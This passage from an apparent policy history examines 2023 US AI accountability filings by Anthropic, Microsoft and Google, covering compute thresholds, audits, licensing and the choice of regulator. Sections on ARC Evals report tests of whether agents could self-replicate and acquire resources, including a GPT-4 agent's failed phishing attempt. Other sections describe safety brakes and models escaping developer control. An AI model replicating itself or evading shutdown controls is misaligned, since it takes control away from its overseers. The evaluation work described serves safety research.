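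Anthropic wanted the register to be confidential, with legal protections against public disclosure, theft and espionage, although it thought the commitment to pre-register could be public. The filing headed this proposal "Require pre-registration for large AI training runs". *Charting a path to AI accountability*, Anthropic's public summary from the same week, changed "Require" to "Establish" but kept almost the same details.

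Anthropic considered 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or higher a plausible bar "for now", and thought the exact figure needed more research. It did not explain how it had arrived at this number. A common rule of thumb shows what size of model it implies:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, each parameter accounts for roughly two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training process works out how to correct it. A model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (a trillion) and 1.67 × 10<sup>13</sup> training tokens therefore needs

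6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.67 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

A model half that size would reach the same total with twice as much text. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week. At that rate, 25,000 chips would take about 21 weeks to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A real run would take longer because chips don't sustain their top speed.

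This was far more computing power than any model on the market had used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, estimates that GPT-4 used about a fifth of the proposed compute threshold. The table gives its estimates for GPT-4 and some later models.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Share of 10<sup>26</sup> | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
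| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 21% | Low precision |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16% | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 38% | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 64% | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 150% | Speculative |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 460% | High precision |

Most developers don't publish these totals. Epoch AI had to infer some of them from models' benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 in its tests. It thinks Claude Opus 4's total was probably between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so that model could be on either side of the bar. Epoch AI has since put the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

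Anthropic's own models were even further below the registration threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives an estimate of 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for Claude 2, the company's model of mid-2023, so Anthropic could have used about 25 times as much computing power before having to register a training run. Like OpenAI's licensing proposal, registration would have put no immediate burden on the company that suggested it. The high threshold also had a public justification, because it would have given the government time to set up a register before any company had to use it.

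According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was Grok-3, released in February 2025, about 20 months after Anthropic's June 2023 proposal. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections are very uncertain, with 61 models by 2030 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. Even in the conservative scenario, a rule that initially covered no models would cover dozens within a few years, so regulators would have to raise the threshold or handle many more registrations.

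Heim and Koessler see more efficient algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold over time, but they also see reasons to raise it, for instance if models just above it turn out to pose little risk or if it begins to burden smaller companies. Anthropic didn't propose a procedure for deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, also used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an example of a simple threshold, and President Biden's executive order adopted the figure in October. The shared figure does not show that Anthropic's filing was the source. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls the order's threshold arbitrary.

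### Can Anthropic reject computing thresholds and use one?

When NTIA asked how to scale accountability to risk, Anthropic argued against relying on "size or computing thresholds" because these change rapidly as technology advances. It preferred to test models of any size for dangerous capabilities. Yet it had suggested 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as grounds for an audit in its previous answer, and it used the same figure for registering large training runs in the next.

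The registration threshold is compatible with the criticism, since nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler argue for using computing power as an initial filter to select models for regulators to examine, and capability tests to help decide which safeguards those models need. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats computing power as most useful for initially identifying models.

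The audit threshold is harder to justify, because an audit before release examines a finished model, and a capability test could decide whether that model needs one. Anthropic explained that sufficiently meaningful tests did not exist yet and that computing power could serve as a stopgap. This position is coherent, but until researchers developed such tests, the government would be using the kind of rule that Anthropic itself expected to cover too many models or too few.

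The stopgap could fail when a model is improved after its main training run. Heim and Koessler report that such improvements can raise capabilities by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. A model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP might then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The developer could remain far below 10<sup>26</sup>, because this extra training usually adds only about 1% to the total. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a related problem in which one developer openly releases a model below the threshold and another trains it further until their combined computation exceeds the threshold.

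Anthropic wanted a new audit whenever an altered model performed dramatically differently on a capability test, even if nobody had retrained it. But a rule based on computing power doesn't require the developer to run the test that would reveal the difference.

The computing threshold, which Anthropic called a stopgap, could easily become permanent even if good tests are developed. Anthropic proposed to evaluate "all models" against the risk threshold, which, taken literally, would include student projects. It probably did not intend this, because it also wrote that regulation should focus mainly on highly capable models. Since testing is expensive, regulators would still need a simple way to decide which models to test, and the obvious candidate is the computing power used to train them.

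### Outside testers and the Alignment Research Center

Anthropic wanted the government to require external red teaming before developers release advanced AI systems. NIST could organise the testing centrally, or independent researchers could do it through an API, an interface that lets them use a model without having a copy. Anthropic did not define "advanced" or set a computing threshold for this testing, so the requirement might have applied to successors of Claude and GPT-4 long before registration did.

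Anthropic also wanted good external red teaming services to exist before the requirement took effect. Nearly everyone skilled at red teaming worked for AI companies, and Anthropic thought expertise in a field such as biology or security was not enough without experience of getting models to show concerning behaviour. The condition is reasonable, but Anthropic attached no date to it, so a company that wanted to delay the mandate could keep arguing that the outside testers weren't ready.

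Anthropic thought that auditors of highly capable models needed more access than an ordinary customer gets, including the ability to fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular task. A model may fail a task at first but succeed after this further training, so an auditor who can't fine-tune it may underestimate what a malicious customer could do by fine-tuning it.

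Giving the auditor the model's weights would solve this problem but make theft more likely. Anthropic preferred an API through which auditors could fine-tune a model without seeing the weights. It was building one for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which it called its independent auditing partner. Some later tests might still require direct access to the weights, especially those that examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic thought staff exchanges between companies and auditors could ease the conflict between access and security.

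These views drew on Anthropic's work with ARC since November 2022 to test whether its language model could "survive and spread", meaning copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Anthropic found that auditors still relied heavily on company staff, who knew best how to get a model to perform, and that this took up a lot of the company's resources. It acknowledged that its staff's involvement created a conflict of interest, since a company has an incentive not to find dangerous capabilities in its own product. It also concluded that auditors would need both engineering and research expertise to reach an informed, independent judgment.

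In October, Anthropic added that it had expected the collaboration to be straightforward but ended up providing full-time help, which took people away from its own evaluations. ARC had limited what it disclosed about its methods, as auditors usually do to protect the integrity of an audit. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about those methods.

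ARC Evals, the centre's evaluations team, published its first report on this work in August 2023. The team built four agents (programs that let Claude or GPT-4 run code and browse the internet) and gave them twelve tasks of increasing difficulty. The agents completed only the easiest ones. When the team told a GPT-4 agent to get a student's university password with a fraudulent email, it researched someone else with the same name, designed an unconvincing login page and got stuck on a web-hosting site. ARC Evals thought it unlikely that casual users could turn either model into a dangerous autonomous agent, but did not consider the results a reliable upper limit on what the models could do.

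One comparison in the report supports Anthropic's argument about fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 to be more helpful and less harmful before launching it, and the launched version completed three more tasks than an earlier version. That fine-tuning was unrelated to the tasks, so training the model for them might have helped even more. ARC could not check this in its tests before GPT-4's release, because OpenAI let it use several versions of the model but not fine-tune them.

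Anthropic's auditor, ARC Evals, became METR, a separate nonprofit, according to the EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. METR was still assessing Anthropic's work in March 2026, when it published an external review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

### Measures Anthropic listed only as possible

After describing pre-registration, Anthropic wrote that the government "could also explore" tracking and regulating advanced models and the components needed to build them. It listed five possible parts of such a system:

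- a registry of transfers and uses of the most advanced AI chips
- pre-registration and safety verification of large new training runs
- compliance audits, through remote or on-site monitoring
- enforcement actions against developers that don't comply
- tracking of exports of weights and code for models above a certain capability threshold

The next recommendation is to "consider" stricter measures, including controlling access to advanced models and their components. The chip registry and the enforcement actions do not appear in the filing's opening summary or in Anthropic's version for the public.

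Anthropic's firmer proposals, including the register of training runs, would be difficult to enforce without these tentative ones. A developer could hide a training run by not registering it. With a chip registry, officials might notice that a company had enough hardware for an unregistered run, and on-site monitoring would let them investigate. Enforcement powers would let them penalize companies that didn't comply.

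How restrictive the system would be also depends on when the "safety verification of large new model runs" would take place, which Anthropic did not specify. Verification before a run would mean that developers needed someone's approval to train, much like the licence that Anthropic had not requested, while verification afterwards would add little to the risk threshold. Anthropic said only that the system would have to be robust, protect privacy and impose a minimal burden so as not to harm US competitiveness.

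### Limits on regulation

Anthropic also told NTIA that it opposed, for the time being, any requirement that companies build interpretable models, meaning models whose internal workings people can understand. Researchers could not yet explain how large models worked or even measure how interpretable a model was, so no developer could comply. Anthropic asked for research grants instead, and thought requirements for especially capable models might become reasonable later. As a leader in this research, it would have benefited from the grants, but by saying the science wasn't ready it was also acknowledging the limits of its own methods.

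Anthropic argued that audits and disclosures could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses to rivals or hostile states. It wanted auditors to receive only the information they needed and to follow strict security practices. It said companies that deploy AI should have to disclose some information about how they evaluate it and what they find, but could keep the details from the public if publishing them would compromise intellectual property or confidential information.

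Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic went further and suggested that companies might certify their own compliance with audits, or use auditors who sign nondisclosure agreements and publish only high-level findings. Self-certification fits poorly with the filing's emphasis on independent testing. Anthropic did suggest one safeguard against abuse, legal protection for whistleblowers who report serious safety violations to a government authority after exhausting their company's internal procedures.

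Anthropic wanted auditors to be flexible enough to catch threats "without undermining US competitiveness". This condition could weaken an audit considerably, because delaying a major release nearly always helps a competitor. Anthropic thought auditors and companies should treat testing as joint research in the near term, and it asked policymakers not to set static standards during that period. In the longer term, it wanted NIST or another agency to develop standards that companies would comply with.

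Anthropic opposed laws that would make model developers solely responsible for every harm their models cause. It argued that developers can't predict or control all the uses of a general-purpose technology, and that businesses and individuals who use it should bear some responsibility. Sharing responsibility in this way would protect Anthropic from lawsuits over its customers' conduct. But Anthropic also wrote that carefully designed liability rules could penalise companies that fail to evaluate their systems adequately and disclose the risks, a standard that would apply to Anthropic too.

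## June 2023: Microsoft and Google disagree on a new regulator

Microsoft and Google also answered NTIA in June 2023 and gave conflicting advice about who should regulate AI. Microsoft wanted licences for advanced models and for the data centres that run them. Google wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own industries, with technical advice from NIST, and argued against what it called a "Department of AI". Senior people at both companies had signed the extinction statement about two weeks earlier, so different levels of concern about the worst outcomes probably don't fully explain the disagreement.

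Most of what the press reported about the two filings comes from trade journalists. Torres, in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*, summarised both and gave Microsoft's length as 16 pages and Google's as 33, compared with six for OpenAI's. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability* also summarised both, and the libertarian magazine Reason quoted Google's at greater length. These accounts are good evidence of what the companies proposed but weaker evidence of what they left out. For instance, Torres's summary of Microsoft's filing doesn't mention licensing, the company's most far-reaching proposal, although Search Engine Journal's does.

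### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft organised its proposals around the layers of a tech stack, each of which depends on the one beneath it. In the AI stack, the top layer is applications, the middle layer is models, and the bottom layer is data centres. For example, a hospital might buy an application that drafts letters to patients. The application might use GPT-4 to write the text, and GPT-4 might run in one of Microsoft's data centres.

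The people in charge of each layer can prevent different kinds of harm. The hospital knows its patients and can have a doctor check every letter, but it can't retrain GPT-4 or find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI can do both but knows little about the hospital. The data centre's operator may know little about the letters or the model's abilities, but it can cut off the computing power. Microsoft therefore wanted the law to address the risks at each layer separately.

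| Layer | Example | What Microsoft proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Software that drafts letters to patients | Enforcement of existing laws and regulations |
| Models | GPT-4 | Licensing requirements for foundation models |
| Data centres | The building and chips that GPT-4 runs on | Licensing requirements for infrastructure providers |

At the application layer, Microsoft's position was close to Google's. If the hospital's software breached patients' privacy, the authorities that already enforce health privacy law would deal with it. The companies disagreed about how to regulate the models themselves.

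Microsoft also supported licensing data centres more firmly than OpenAI did. OpenAI had written only that licensing at the level of computing providers "could" be a useful addition, while Microsoft, one of the largest such providers, made it part of its main recommendation on regulation.

### The blueprint of 25 May

Microsoft had explained its plan more fully in *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint published on 25 May 2023, less than three weeks before NTIA's deadline. The blueprint proposed a new government agency to license highly capable models. Developers would notify the agency before large training runs, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and external experts test them before release. The plan combined the advance notice that Anthropic wanted with the licences that OpenAI supported.

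The blueprint also proposed "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid or the water supply. The government would define which systems were risky enough to need a brake, and the law would require their operators to build one in and test it regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centres, which would provide a second way to stop them.

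If an AI system balancing supply and demand on a power grid began to disconnect hospitals, the operator's brake would return control to human engineers. If the brake failed, the data centre could shut the system down, provided the grid could run without it.

This kind of brake works on a system that someone has deliberately put in charge of infrastructure. It would not stop a criminal who uses a model to write malware and then attacks the grid from outside, or someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen. It would also be little use against a model that had copied itself to computers elsewhere, one of the dangers in the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. For these risks, Microsoft's plan depended on licensing and controlling who could use the models.

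Microsoft borrowed the idea of know-your-customer duties from banks, which must verify who their clients are so that criminals can't bank anonymously. Smith (2023), Microsoft's vice chair and president, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September that developers should have to know "their customer, their cloud, and their content". This means checking who gets access to a powerful model, knowing which data centres it runs in, and making sure people can tell when AI has generated something. The checks on customers and data centres matter most for catastrophic risk because they could help keep a dangerous model away from people who intend to misuse it.

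According to Torres, Microsoft included "know your content" requirements in its NTIA filing. Neither she nor Search Engine Journal mentions customer checks, safety brakes or a new agency. Microsoft may have discussed these elsewhere in the filing, but they were not among its main recommendations. The consultation was about giving outsiders reliable information, so labels for AI-generated content also fit it better than emergency controls for power stations.

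Microsoft still supported the proposals in September, when Smith asked senators for both safety brakes and know-your-customer rules. However, he applied the brakes to "highly capable AI models used in critical infrastructure". Read literally, this excludes a simple but badly designed AI system that controls a water plant, which the blueprint's wording could have covered.

Smith was testifying about a legislative framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, under which an independent oversight body would license advanced AI. He said the framework already included many of Microsoft's principles. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, the version of his testimony on Microsoft's website, he also said he hoped the senators would make more room for AI's opportunities, especially in government services. Microsoft (2023) had pledged in July to support a licensing regime for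 highly capable models, and the company has also backed a "globally coordinated licensing regime" for them in a separate policy document.

### The registry and Microsoft's other recommendations

Microsoft asked NTIA for a public registry of high-risk AI systems. The registry would inform the public about those systems, whereas the registration of training runs that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed would give officials early warning of new models.

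How much the registry would reveal about catastrophic risk depends on what "high-risk" means, and neither Torres nor Search Engine Journal reports a definition. The EU's AI Act uses the term mainly for sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. A registry using that definition would list software for sorting job applicants but could omit a chatbot able to explain how to make a nerve agent. A definition based on capabilities would give the opposite result. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), NTIA's report on the consultation, suggests a government registry of high-risk *deployments*, which is closer to the EU's approach.

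Licensing and the registry came under two of Microsoft's six recommendations. The others were less controversial:

- use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from January 2023, to speed up the adoption of impact assessments and red teaming, especially for high-risk systems
- give regulators larger budgets, train them and lawmakers in the new technology, and coordinate the work of different agencies
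- pay for research on realistic evaluation benchmarks, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on how people interact with AI
- develop international standards, with the ISO 27001 series on information security as a model

The recommendation on regulators' budgets also matters for the licensing proposal, because an agency that can't afford specialists would have to rely on a developer's own account of what its model can do. A licence from such an agency might reassure the public without making the model safer.

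Microsoft also described its own practices, as OpenAI had. It assessed the likely impact of its systems, gave high-risk ones additional oversight, kept documentation showing they were fit for purpose, managed its data and used red teams to look for failures. It published transparency notes about its AI services and presented its new Bing search engine as an example of this approach.

Search Engine Journal reports that the programme aims to ensure "that machines remain under human control". Microsoft used the phrase for an internal programme of impact assessments, documentation and human supervision, which are ordinary ways to manage a product. Although the phrase resembles AI safety researchers' concerns about loss of control, on its own it's weak evidence that Microsoft was warning NTIA about an AI catastrophe.

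### Google's hub and spokes

Google had published its own policy agenda on 19 May, six days before Microsoft's blueprint. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, introduced it in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (Walker, 2023) under the headings of opportunity, responsibility and security. He became the main public advocate for the approach that Google recommended to NTIA.

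Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* quotes Google's support for a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central agency such as NIST would inform the regulators that oversee AI in particular sectors. As the hub, NIST would supply technical knowledge, such as its risk management framework, that every regulator needs and few could develop alone. The spokes, which are the agencies that already regulate finance, health care, transport and other industries, would apply that knowledge using their existing legal powers and explain to companies how those powers cover AI.

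If a bank used AI to decide who gets a loan, for example, NIST might publish methods for measuring the system's errors and biases. Financial regulators would decide which errors break lending law and would investigate the bank. A developer of medical software could use some of the same methods, but health regulators would judge its product by how well it diagnosed patients. No agency would have to approve the underlying model before either company built a product on it.

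Google objected mainly that a new agency would issue "upstream rules", which apply to a technology before anyone knows how people will use it. Google thought such rules could not suit every setting. Walker told the Washington Post, as PYMNTS reported, that AI would affect so many sectors that "we need regulators who understand the unique nuances in each of those areas". He argued in The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI ‘going surprisingly well’* (2023) that the country needed "every agency to be an AI agency". He accepted that existing laws might fall short and wanted new policies to fill the gaps rather than start from scratch.

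Google had made this argument before OpenAI called for licences. In comments on the first draft of NIST's framework, it agreed that risks are "deeply dependent on the specific application and context of use". It also acknowledged that many of the risks the framework was meant to address were poorly understood and hard to measure.

### Deployers, legal barriers and everyday products

Google did accept that some AI systems needed extra rules. Torres reports that it suggested a risk-based approach in which deployers of high-risk systems would document them and undergo independent risk assessments. A deployer is the organisation that puts a system to use, such as the bank in the example above. Google also supported risk-based assessments during development, so it was not asking for developers to be exempt from scrutiny.

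Placing duties on deployers makes sense for harms that depend on where a model is used. A bank, for example, knows who its loan applicants are and can check whether its system treats them fairly. But deployers are badly placed to look for dangerous capabilities. They usually reach the model through an API, may not be able to fine-tune it, and have no reason to check whether it could help someone build a weapon.

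Google also asked policymakers to remove legal barriers to accountability work. Torres doesn't say which ones, but Anthropic's filing gives an example. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, Anthropic asked for guidance on antitrust law so that AI companies could work together on safety. Rivals that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel, even if they only want time to fix a dangerous flaw they have all found. Antitrust guidance was one of the few ways NTIA could help companies act on severe risks without a new regulator.

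Google also told NTIA that generative AI and large language models are only some of the many kinds of AI, and asked that new regulations not hinder services such as Search, Gmail, Maps and Translate. The request was reasonable, because a law that covered "AI" without defining it could apply to a spam filter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tried to avoid the same problem by mostly limiting their strictest proposals to the most capable models.

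Google also wanted policymakers to recognise that imperfect AI systems can still improve services, lower costs and make help available to more people. Google Translate is a good example, since a traveller may be better off with a clumsy translation than with none. The same reasoning is less persuasive for a model that is nearly always useful but could, on rare occasions, help someone cause mass casualties, because a single case might outweigh all the benefits.

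### Extreme risks in Google's filing

Shevlane and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, had urged policymakers to require external audits of highly capable general-purpose systems. Google's reply to NTIA was an obvious place to repeat this advice.

The press coverage of Google's filing, by Torres, Search Engine Journal, Reason and the Washington Examiner, does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or dangerous-capability evaluations. The closest subject in Torres's summary is Google's wish for countries to coordinate on "geopolitical security", and she gives no further detail.

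The trade coverage suggests that Google gave extreme risks little or no prominence. Torres and Search Engine Journal both mention dangerous or hazardous capabilities in their summaries of OpenAI's six pages, and Search Engine Journal also notes Anthropic's concern about deception and autonomy. If Google had made extreme risks a major theme, at least one of them would probably have reported it. The coverage can't show that Google never mentioned the subject, because journalists with only a few paragraphs for 33 pages could have missed it.

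Search Engine Journal's summary would help to explain this. Google reportedly recommended approaches aimed at the *most likely* ways AI could significantly affect society. A regulator who followed this advice would start with loans, medical advice and hiring. Shevlane and colleagues had defined extreme risks by the scale of the harm, regardless of its likelihood. An engineered pandemic could be far less likely than a biased lending decision and still deserve more attention, because it could kill so many people.

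Google had no obligation to raise extreme risks, since NTIA's questions hardly touched on them. Raising them would also have made its case for hub-and-spoke oversight harder to present, because that approach is easiest to defend with examples that fall under an existing regulator. This explanation is an inference from the filing, and Google didn't state it. The omission doesn't show that Google took extreme risks lightly, and its own laboratory was helping to develop tests for them.

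### Who should oversee a general-purpose model?

According to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*, OpenAI and Microsoft had called for a new national agency to license developers, while Google thought that the necessary agencies already existed. This fairly describes Altman's Senate testimony and Microsoft's blueprint. But OpenAI did not propose an agency in its NTIA filing, and neither trade summary reports that Microsoft did in its own.

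Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who was also on OpenAI's board at the time, described the choice as between "existing regulatory authorities that work in specific sectors" and something centralised for every kind of AI. Licensing is a separate question, because Congress could give an existing department the power to license models, or set up a new agency that only collects information. A company could oppose a new agency and still support licences, although Google showed no sign of doing so.

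The argument for a central regulator starts from the fact that no sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model itself. This matters most when the harm doesn't involve a regulated business. If someone uses a chatbot at home to plan a biological attack, a sector regulator has no bank or hospital to inspect. If a thief copies the model from its developer before release, there is no product on sale to inspect either.

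Expertise is another reason for a single regulator. The Center for AI Policy, which advocated strict AI regulation, argued that one dedicated regulator would evaluate general-purpose models better than 20 regulators, "none of which really understand the technology well". Few agencies could hire enough specialists to test such models, and separate teams would duplicate much of each other's work.

Supporters of Google's approach could reply that regulators also need to understand the fields where AI is used. An expert in language models may not know how doctors use a diagnosis or how a bank's staff override a credit score. The Washington Examiner reports a similar argument from sceptics in the industry and free-market advocates, who thought that a single agency would either cover too many uses of AI to understand them all or write rules so broad that they ignored the differences between, say,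 health care and transport. The agency would also need new revenue, and licences could hold back open-source developers.

Existing agencies could also act sooner, because Congress would not have to create them. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, pointed out in its comments that some existing rules already took AI into account. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, could pursue a company that used software to commit fraud. Consumer Reports, which tests products and advocates for consumers, wanted the FTC to take the lead because its powers already extend across much of the economy. This was a third option, in which an existing agency would serve as the central AI regulator.

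According to The Hill, the FTC, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had all promised to enforce existing laws against unfair uses of AI. Their promises support Google's claim that the government could already deal with many harms. But these agencies handle consumer protection and civil rights, and none is responsible for preventing biological attacks or stopping a model from escaping its developer's control. Google could have added security agencies, which employ weapons experts, as spokes, but those agencies would still have needed the power to make a developer hand over its model for testing.

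NIST's lack of authority was the most practical weakness in Google's plan. The Washington Examiner noted that NIST can't enforce rules and that Congress would have to give it more power. Google still supported hub-and-spoke oversight in later recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on Google's AI Principles* responded that NIST "is not a regulator and doesn't want to become one". Companies can ignore NIST's standards. The Center said it could support the hub-and-spoke model if the central agency had real regulatory authority.

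This objection is not decisive for a bank or a hospital, because NIST can give advice while another agency can enforce the law. It is much stronger for a general-purpose model before release, which may not yet fall under any sector regulator's jurisdiction. The hub would then be the only part of the system able to act, and it could only publish guidance.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was more worried about the harm from acting too early. According to Reason, it told NTIA that would-be regulators tended to "stress worst-case scenarios" and so treated new AI products as guilty until proven innocent. Reason added that licences could delay or deny Americans the benefits of AI in medicine, transport and education. This is a serious objection if the worst cases are remote, but it is less persuasive when a mistake would be irreversible, because it would be too late to require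 a licence after a model had contributed to an engineered pandemic.

Microsoft's layers suggest a way to combine the two positions. Sector regulators could supervise applications, as Google wanted, while a central body dealt only with the few models that might be dangerous however they were used. NTIA's eventual report went some way in this direction. Goodman lists sector-specific accountability with "cross-sectoral horizontal capacity" among the areas on which commenters largely agreed, and recommends building that capacity "in existing agencies or new bodies". NTIA therefore left open whether to create a new regulator, the question on which Google and Microsoft disagreed.

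The dispute is therefore mainly about whether anyone should control models before they have a particular use. Google had the better argument on ordinary harms, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and risky in another, but its approach left a gap on catastrophic misuse that more guidance from NIST could not close. Google has since moved closer to this view. Its June 2026 paper, *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America*, treats the national security risks of frontier AI separately from the effects of widely deployed AI and argues that they need "different regulatory regimes".

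### What each company stood to gain

Both companies had commercial reasons to prefer what they recommended. Neither said that these reasons influenced its filing, so the connection is an inference.

Microsoft sold computing power as well as software, and its data centres ran OpenAI's models. A licence for data centres would require security measures, staff and paperwork that Microsoft could afford more easily than a small competitor. Critics had already raised the same concern about protecting incumbents in response to OpenAI's proposal. Microsoft later invested even more in computing infrastructure. According to its *Winning the AI race* (2025), it was spending more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a single financial year, over half of it in the United States.

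Microsoft's preference for existing law at the application layer was convenient too, because it was adding AI to products it already sold, such as Bing. But its plan would also have required Microsoft to get licences for its own data centres and to check its customers, some of whom might have moved to a less demanding provider abroad. This may be one reason it wanted international coordination.

Google used AI in products with enormous numbers of users. In an earlier filing on the White House budget office's draft principles for regulating AI, Google had said that AI made Search, Gmail, Maps, Photos, YouTube and Android more useful. A new agency with authority over all AI could have examined all of these products. Under hub-and-spoke oversight, Google would deal mostly with regulators and laws it already knew, and many of the new duties for high-risk systems would fall on the organisations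 that deployed those systems.

Google was also trying to catch up with ChatGPT in mid-2023. A licence requirement for future models could have delayed Google's next release while GPT-4 remained on sale. That gave Google a reason to oppose OpenAI's proposal in particular, although a company with its resources could probably have got a licence easily.

Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) also contrasted Microsoft and OpenAI, which relied largely on closed systems, with Google and Meta, which had been promoting more open ones. A developer that releases a model's weights can't check who uses them, so open release is hard to reconcile with know-your-customer rules. Google had long released AI software tools such as TensorFlow for anyone to use. But Axios was writing in March 2024, and Google's leading models were closed at the time of the June 2023 filings, so this explanation fits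 Meta better than it fits Google.

Commercial interests can't fully explain the disagreement. Like Microsoft, Google owned large data centres, sold computing power to other developers and ran a leading AI laboratory. If licensing protected large incumbents, it would have protected Google as well.

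## July to October 2023: the OSTP request and the White House commitments

Google answered OSTP's request on national AI priorities, which closed on 7 July 2023, and the press covered its reply. A search without access to OSTP's docket found no replies from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, but they may have filed. Two weeks after the deadline, all four companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. These covered biological weapons and models that copy themselves, which OpenAI had not mentioned to NTIA in June.

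### Google's reply to OSTP

MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that OSTP had received 491 comments, and summarised those from Google and IBM. Both companies opposed what the article calls a single AI "super regulator" and wanted the government to implement NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in full. Google had likewise warned NTIA against a "Department of AI" in June. IBM told OSTP that it wanted "every agency to be an AI agency", a slogan that Google's Kent Walker also used that year.

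Most of Google's filing concerned the federal government's shortage of AI staff, which was a new emphasis. Google wanted policymakers to address the shortage by broadening the talent pipeline. It also asked Congress to authorise and fund a national research resource for AI, and asked the White House to create a National AI Security and Competitiveness Council. Although the council's name includes "security", the only task MeriTalk mentions for it is to look for gaps in research and development. The staffing proposal fits Google's hub-and-spoke plan, under which existing agencies would oversee AI and so need staff who understand it.

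MeriTalk reports nothing from Google on licensing, model evaluations or severe risk, but this is weak evidence that Google left them out. MeriTalk writes for people who work in and around federal agencies, and it described OSTP's whole request as being about agencies' use of generative AI, though only a few of the 29 questions were about that. A reporter interested in agencies' use of AI would naturally pick out the passages on staffing.

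The table shows where OSTP gave companies an opening to discuss severe risk.

| Theme | Questions | Openings for severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rights, safety and national security | 1–8 | Safety measures and who should set them (1), harms from large language models (2), oversight, including licensing (3), national security risks (7) |
| Equity and civil rights | 9–13 | None directly |
| Democracy and civic participation | 14–16 | AI-generated content and elections (15), on a broad definition |
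| Economic growth and jobs | 17–23 | None directly |
| Public services | 24–28 | Risks of generative AI within government (27) |
| Anything else | 29 | Open to any subject |

Even the first group of questions was partly about other subjects. Questions 4 to 6 were about the security benefits of AI, such as finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers do, and question 8 was about greenhouse gases. Google's passages on staffing best match question 22, on strengthening the AI workforce, and the questions on public services. Google's request for a research resource is harder to match to a question. OSTP had explained that its list covered research less fully because of other recent consultations, one of which had been about this same resource.

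TechTarget's *White House receives feedback on national AI priorities* reports that the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, used its reply to the request to call for federal agencies and the White House to develop a way of assessing "powerful and unprecedented frontier AI models" before deployment. It wanted the assessment to be mandatory for models that receive federal funding. Taken literally, that rule would not cover models that companies paid for themselves, as the leading laboratories did for most of theirs. The article also covers replies from IBM, the research nonprofit MITRE and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, but doesn't discuss one from any of the four companies.

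### The commitments of 21 July

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), wrote that the Biden administration "brokered" the safeguards. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, of which the first three matter most for catastrophic risk.

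Under the first, companies agreed to red-team new models before major public releases, using both their own staff and independent experts, and to give "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as whether a system makes weapons easier to design, acquire or use
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a system to other systems and tools, including its capacity to control physical systems
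- the capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate"
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Nuclear weapons are not on the list, although NIST included them when it asked about similar dangers in December. The item on cyber capabilities comes with the qualification that some have defensive uses and might be appropriate to include in a product.
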